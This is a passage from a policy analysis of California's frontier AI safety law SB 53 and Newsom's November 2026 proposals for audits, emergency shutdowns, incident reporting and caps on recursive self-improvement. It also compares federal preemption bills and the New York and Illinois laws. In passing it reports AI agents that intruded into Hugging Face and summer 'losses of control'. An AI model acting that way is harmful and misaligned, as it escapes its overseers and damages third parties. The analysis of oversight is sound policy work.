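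It is less clear who would have to meet the standards. The governor's office wrote in its announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that they would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that includes a two-person start-up with a photo-editing app, though a plan about catastrophic risk is almost certainly not meant to cover such a company. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised a more precise recommendation to count companies that invest heavily in AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which imposes only light duties on a company that has billions of dollars from investors but few paying customers.

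The plan would require outside testing at every stage, from training to deployment. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, said it included "mandatory embedded evaluators". An evaluator inside a company could examine a model while staff were still training it and using it internally. SB 53 does not require a transparency report during that period, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased model.

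The state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or expertise. But the agency left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay them. That decision could determine whether the audits are worth having. Rif Saurous of METR told a State Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want more work from those companies.

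SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure. A company can pay a critical auditor in full and hire a friendlier one the next year. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would address the problem directly. State assignment would also give officials a large role in a field that still has few qualified people.

### Shutdown and incident reports

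Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and outsiders would verify their plans for containing a dangerous model. The state could order an immediate shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it would be a last resort. Woodside wrote that the state could also require a company to take corrective action, which might be enough if, for example, the danger came from one faulty test environment.

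Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director at LawAI, had expected the section on a kill switch to be "kind of silly / not useful" but found its advice on emergency powers very useful. To turn that advice into law, the Legislature would still need to name the official who can order a shutdown, define an emergency, let the company appeal quickly and protect essential services that depend on the model.

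The agency also proposed widening the list of reportable incidents and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. Bullock thought the incident proposals were close to what he would have recommended, but warned that much would depend on a bill's exact wording. For example, a few words in SB 53 about death or bodily injury probably kept most of the summer's losses of control off the list.

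These measures would have done more to inform the state about the July intrusion than to stop it. OpenAI says it did not notice the intrusion itself, and a 48-hour deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Officials also cannot order the shutdown of a model if nobody knows it is out of control.

Two smaller proposals concern parts of SB 53 that Wiener had narrowed or left unfunded. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The other would help fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge would provide steady funding only if audits were mandatory, and it would make each audit more expensive.

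### Limits on recursive self-improvement

The report's newest idea concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. If each model built a better one, capabilities could grow faster than people could test them. Eight days earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, Singer and colleagues had urged California to prepare for fully automated AI research. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limits recursive self-improvement.

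Under the proposals, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. Bullock called this "BANNING" recursive self-improvement, but the governor's office described a power to impose limits, which the state might never use, or use only for the most dangerous forms.

A cap would be hard to define. If it applied only to development "without human input", a company could avoid it by having one engineer approve each step without reading much of the work. A broader cap might restrict ordinary programming tools. The disclosure rule is the more practical first step, because regulators need to know how companies automate their research before they can set a sensible limit. AVERI wanted the first priority of verification organizations to be monitoring progress toward recursive self-improvement.

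### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Required, with a demonstration and outside verification |
| Decision to shut down | The developer, following its own protocol | The developer, or the state in an emergency |
| Outside checks | An annual audit from 2026 | Testing and verification from training to deployment |
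| Choice of auditor | The developer | Left to the Legislature, with assignment by the state as an option |
| Required level of safety | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours for critical incidents |

The state's power to order a shutdown goes furthest beyond SB 1047, which would have required the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction. The audit proposals are also stronger than SB 1047's annual audits, which may miss a model that a company trains, uses and replaces between visits.

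The proposals stop short of the 2024 bill in other respects. The main recommendations listed by the governor's office include neither a duty of reasonable care nor a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Minimum standards could have a similar effect, but only if they were strict. The office also listed no counterpart to SB 1047's shutdown duty for cluster operators. Without such a duty, a shutdown order depends on the developer's cooperation.

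SB 1047 was also a finished bill, with definitions, penalties and starting dates, so its supporters could say exactly what a developer would have to do and its opponents could find the flaws in the wording. Much of the 2024 dispute was about such details, and the new proposals have not yet received that scrutiny.

Newsom changed his position less than it appears. His 2024 veto message did not specifically object to shutdowns or audits, and the incidents of 2026 provided some of the evidence he had asked for. But his broader complaint, that SB 1047 imposed strict rules on large models wherever people used them, would apply equally to testing at every stage of a model's development.

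### Reactions

The day after the release, the governor's office published a collection of reactions, all favorable. Jay Shooster, executive director of Citizen Safe AI, wrote that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a detailed roadmap for independent oversight. Fathom had sponsored SB 813 and once hoped to certify AI models itself, so it may benefit if independent oversight becomes mandatory. Bullock's praise is more informative because he identified specific questions the agency had left open.

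Anthropic was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The statement came from Tino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, who had co-led Newsom's first expert group. Anthropic supports outside evaluation but might not accept state shutdown orders. Its main concern about SB 1047 in 2024 was enforcement before any harm had occurred, and an emergency shutdown order would often come before harm. The wider industry may resist more strongly. In late September, according to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation.

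Some critics thought the focus on a kill switch was too narrow. *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, made that point in its headline in October, before the agency published its wider set of recommendations.

Newsom presented the plan in Washington and asked Congress to adopt it or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Many people expect him to run for president, which gives him a political reason to propose ambitious rules that his successor will have to get through the Legislature.

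### What has to happen before any of this is law

That successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, who takes office in January 2027. On the day of Newsom's order, during the campaign, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

After winning the election, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His statement did not mention limits on recursive self-improvement, so support for that proposal is less certain.

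The recommendations do not bind any company. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026, and any bill would have to pass both houses and get Becerra's signature. Wiener was running for Congress in the fall, so another legislator may have to lead the effort. A court might consider the surcharge for CalCompute a tax, and a tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

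A bill that Becerra signed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. AVERI considered this too slow and urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use powers he already had. Legislators could also make a bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

The agency would then need time to write the standards and certify enough organizations to check compliance. Newsom's May 2027 deadline for the certification rules should help, since the first organizations could be ready by the time a new law took effect. Even on that schedule, mandatory audits would begin at least two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

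## Federal preemption and similar laws in other states

Congress can preempt SB 53, or any stricter law California passes later, with a federal statute. It had not done so by December 2026, and by then New York and Illinois had copied much of SB 53's text.

### The failed moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. It covered state AI laws in general, so the senators who voted to remove it did not necessarily want states to regulate frontier models.

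While Congress was considering preemption, states advanced their own bills. New York's Legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. In Michigan, Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require outside audits, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### The December 2025 order

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that created an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to the CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework*. The task force was to bring its challenges through Justice Department lawsuits, and the funding at risk included broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

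The order could not repeal SB 53, because an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and agency regulations that Congress has given the agency power to make. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

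Without Congress, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 53 is invalid. Preemption would be hard to argue because there is no federal statute on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The department could instead argue that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, as Andreessen Horowitz did against SB 1047. But SB 53 treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, and its costs are small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The First Amendment problem that the working group noted is probably a more serious threat, at least to the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Even if a court struck down that duty, the duty to report incidents confidentially might survive.

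Cutting California's funding would not invalidate SB 53 either. The law would stay in force unless the Legislature repealed it to restore the funding.

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor anyone else was known to have sued over SB 53. The administration's best-known actions against state AI laws have concerned other states and other subjects, although The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as "immediately becoming a top target in Washington". In July 2026, a federal proposal singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk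 in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports.

The Justice Department announced another AI task force in November 2026, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The administration may also have less reason to attack SB 53 than it did in 2025. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House considered requiring government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, which SB 53 does not require.

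### Bills in Congress

The most serious threat to SB 53 in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that proposed a three-year preemption of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it on June 4, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Much of SB 53 fell within its scope, because the draft would have preempted laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

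Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft about overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

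By December 4 there were three major proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan that Obernolte had not formally joined. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

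Trahan's bill is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent verification organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three with support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19,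 and the text is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

If one of these bills passed, SB 53 could remain in force but matter less. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, a developer would have to meet a federal safety standard even if its own framework set a lower one. Stricter California rules, such as those the state proposed in November, could apply in addition to the federal ones.

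Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can still veto bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the midterm elections to leave the states' separate laws in place but thought the elections could lead to a federal standard.

### What the companies proposed

AI companies have put forward their own versions of a federal law. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft in Congress that would have overridden some state laws. After Politico published the draft in October 2026, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web. The imprecise wording could have displaced SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

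OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for national regulation would have private assessors examine models and would hold developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy of the blueprint, points out that the liability rule is only a principle, not a workable standard. It also suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than private assessment, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

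The details of liability would matter in any federal law that preempted state rules. If Congress displaced state negligence law before setting a clear federal standard, people harmed by a model could lose rights they have now.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, soon after Trump's order. The Legislature had passed a much stricter bill that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026. It replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

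Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), the law made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers.

The table compares SB 53 with New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

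| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities | The same thresholds as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
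| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Some older summaries of the RAISE Act give an outdated test for who is covered. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the 2026 amendment replaced with California's revenue test.

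New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such register, but all three states define a large frontier developer in almost the same words, so the lists should largely show which companies SB 53 covers.

**Incident deadlines.** The 72 hours begin when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as they would have under SB 1047. New York and Illinois copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states about whether the developer had to report it. New York has a partial remedy, because the new office that will administer the act can consider requiring more information by regulation.

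**Audits.** In Illinois, an auditor must decide whether a developer has substantially complied with the state's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

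The audit closely resembles the one the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. Neither audit assesses the quality of the framework. CSIS found that New York had also considered mandatory outside checks but dropped them after fierce opposition.

Californians can benefit from the Illinois audits without changing their own law. If a company uses one framework for both states, California's Attorney General could find evidence in its published audit that the company broke SB 53.

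**Penalties.** In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers face them. If Alder, the invented company with $3 billion in annual revenue, broke the same framework three times, it could owe $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two states. The total of $17 million is less than 0.6 percent of its annual revenue. New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its identifying statement.

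The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report on the three laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That helps explain why states copied SB 53. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals had failed, while those closer to companies' existing practice had become law. It also found that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

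### The case for one national rule

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging "patchwork" of state AI laws. Each new law can add its own forms, deadlines and officials, so complying with them all takes more work even if each law is reasonable.

So far the patchwork of state laws is small. A developer can write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expected many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, which could turn the three laws into a de facto national standard.

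California, New York and Illinois also let a developer satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. New York requires copies of any incident reports that the developer sends to federal authorities, while California does not. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires equivalent outside audits.

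The case for a national rule would be stronger if California adopted its November proposals. Three states can easily each ask for a copy of the same document. But if California ordered a company to shut down a model, customers in Texas and Ohio, who did not elect California's officials, could lose it too. Two states could also set incompatible safety standards. Congress could address this by reserving shutdown orders for the federal government and keeping the states' disclosure rules in place.

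Industry groups also warn that state rules will drive companies away, an argument CCIA made against the California and New York laws. But moving would not help much, because the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To avoid the laws, a company would have to give up its customers in all three states, which are among the country's largest economies.

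OpenAI's 2024 argument about federal expertise in national security is also still persuasive. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. This expertise is a good reason for federal testing, but not for preempting state laws before Congress makes the testing mandatory.

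### The case for state action

Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law. He said many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. California had enforceable rules for frontier developers in January 2026, and Congress had still not passed any by that December.

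The federal proposals became stricter in 2026 as more states passed laws, although the summer's hacking incidents probably had more to do with this than the state laws did. This suggests that state laws add to the pressure on Congress to act, though supporters of preemption can argue that they relieve it.

CSIS's argument that states are "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments should inform a federal law, is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects. People can usually compare a state that has a rule with one that does not, but the same few companies will follow all three laws with the same models, so nobody will be able to tell which law changed their behavior. The laws are also too similar to test very different ideas. The main exception is the Illinois audits, which do not begin until 2028.

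States can still make up for a federal law that turns out to be too weak, provided Congress lets them. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, which had both sponsored SB 1047.

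A federal floor would not give companies the single set of rules they want, since any state could go beyond it. The Great American AI Act's three-year limit on preemption was one possible compromise, because states could have legislated again afterward if the federal law proved inadequate. But three years is a long time in this field. SB 53 had been in force for barely six months when OpenAI's agents exposed the gap in its incident rules. If preempted, the Legislature could not have closed that gap until 2029 or later.
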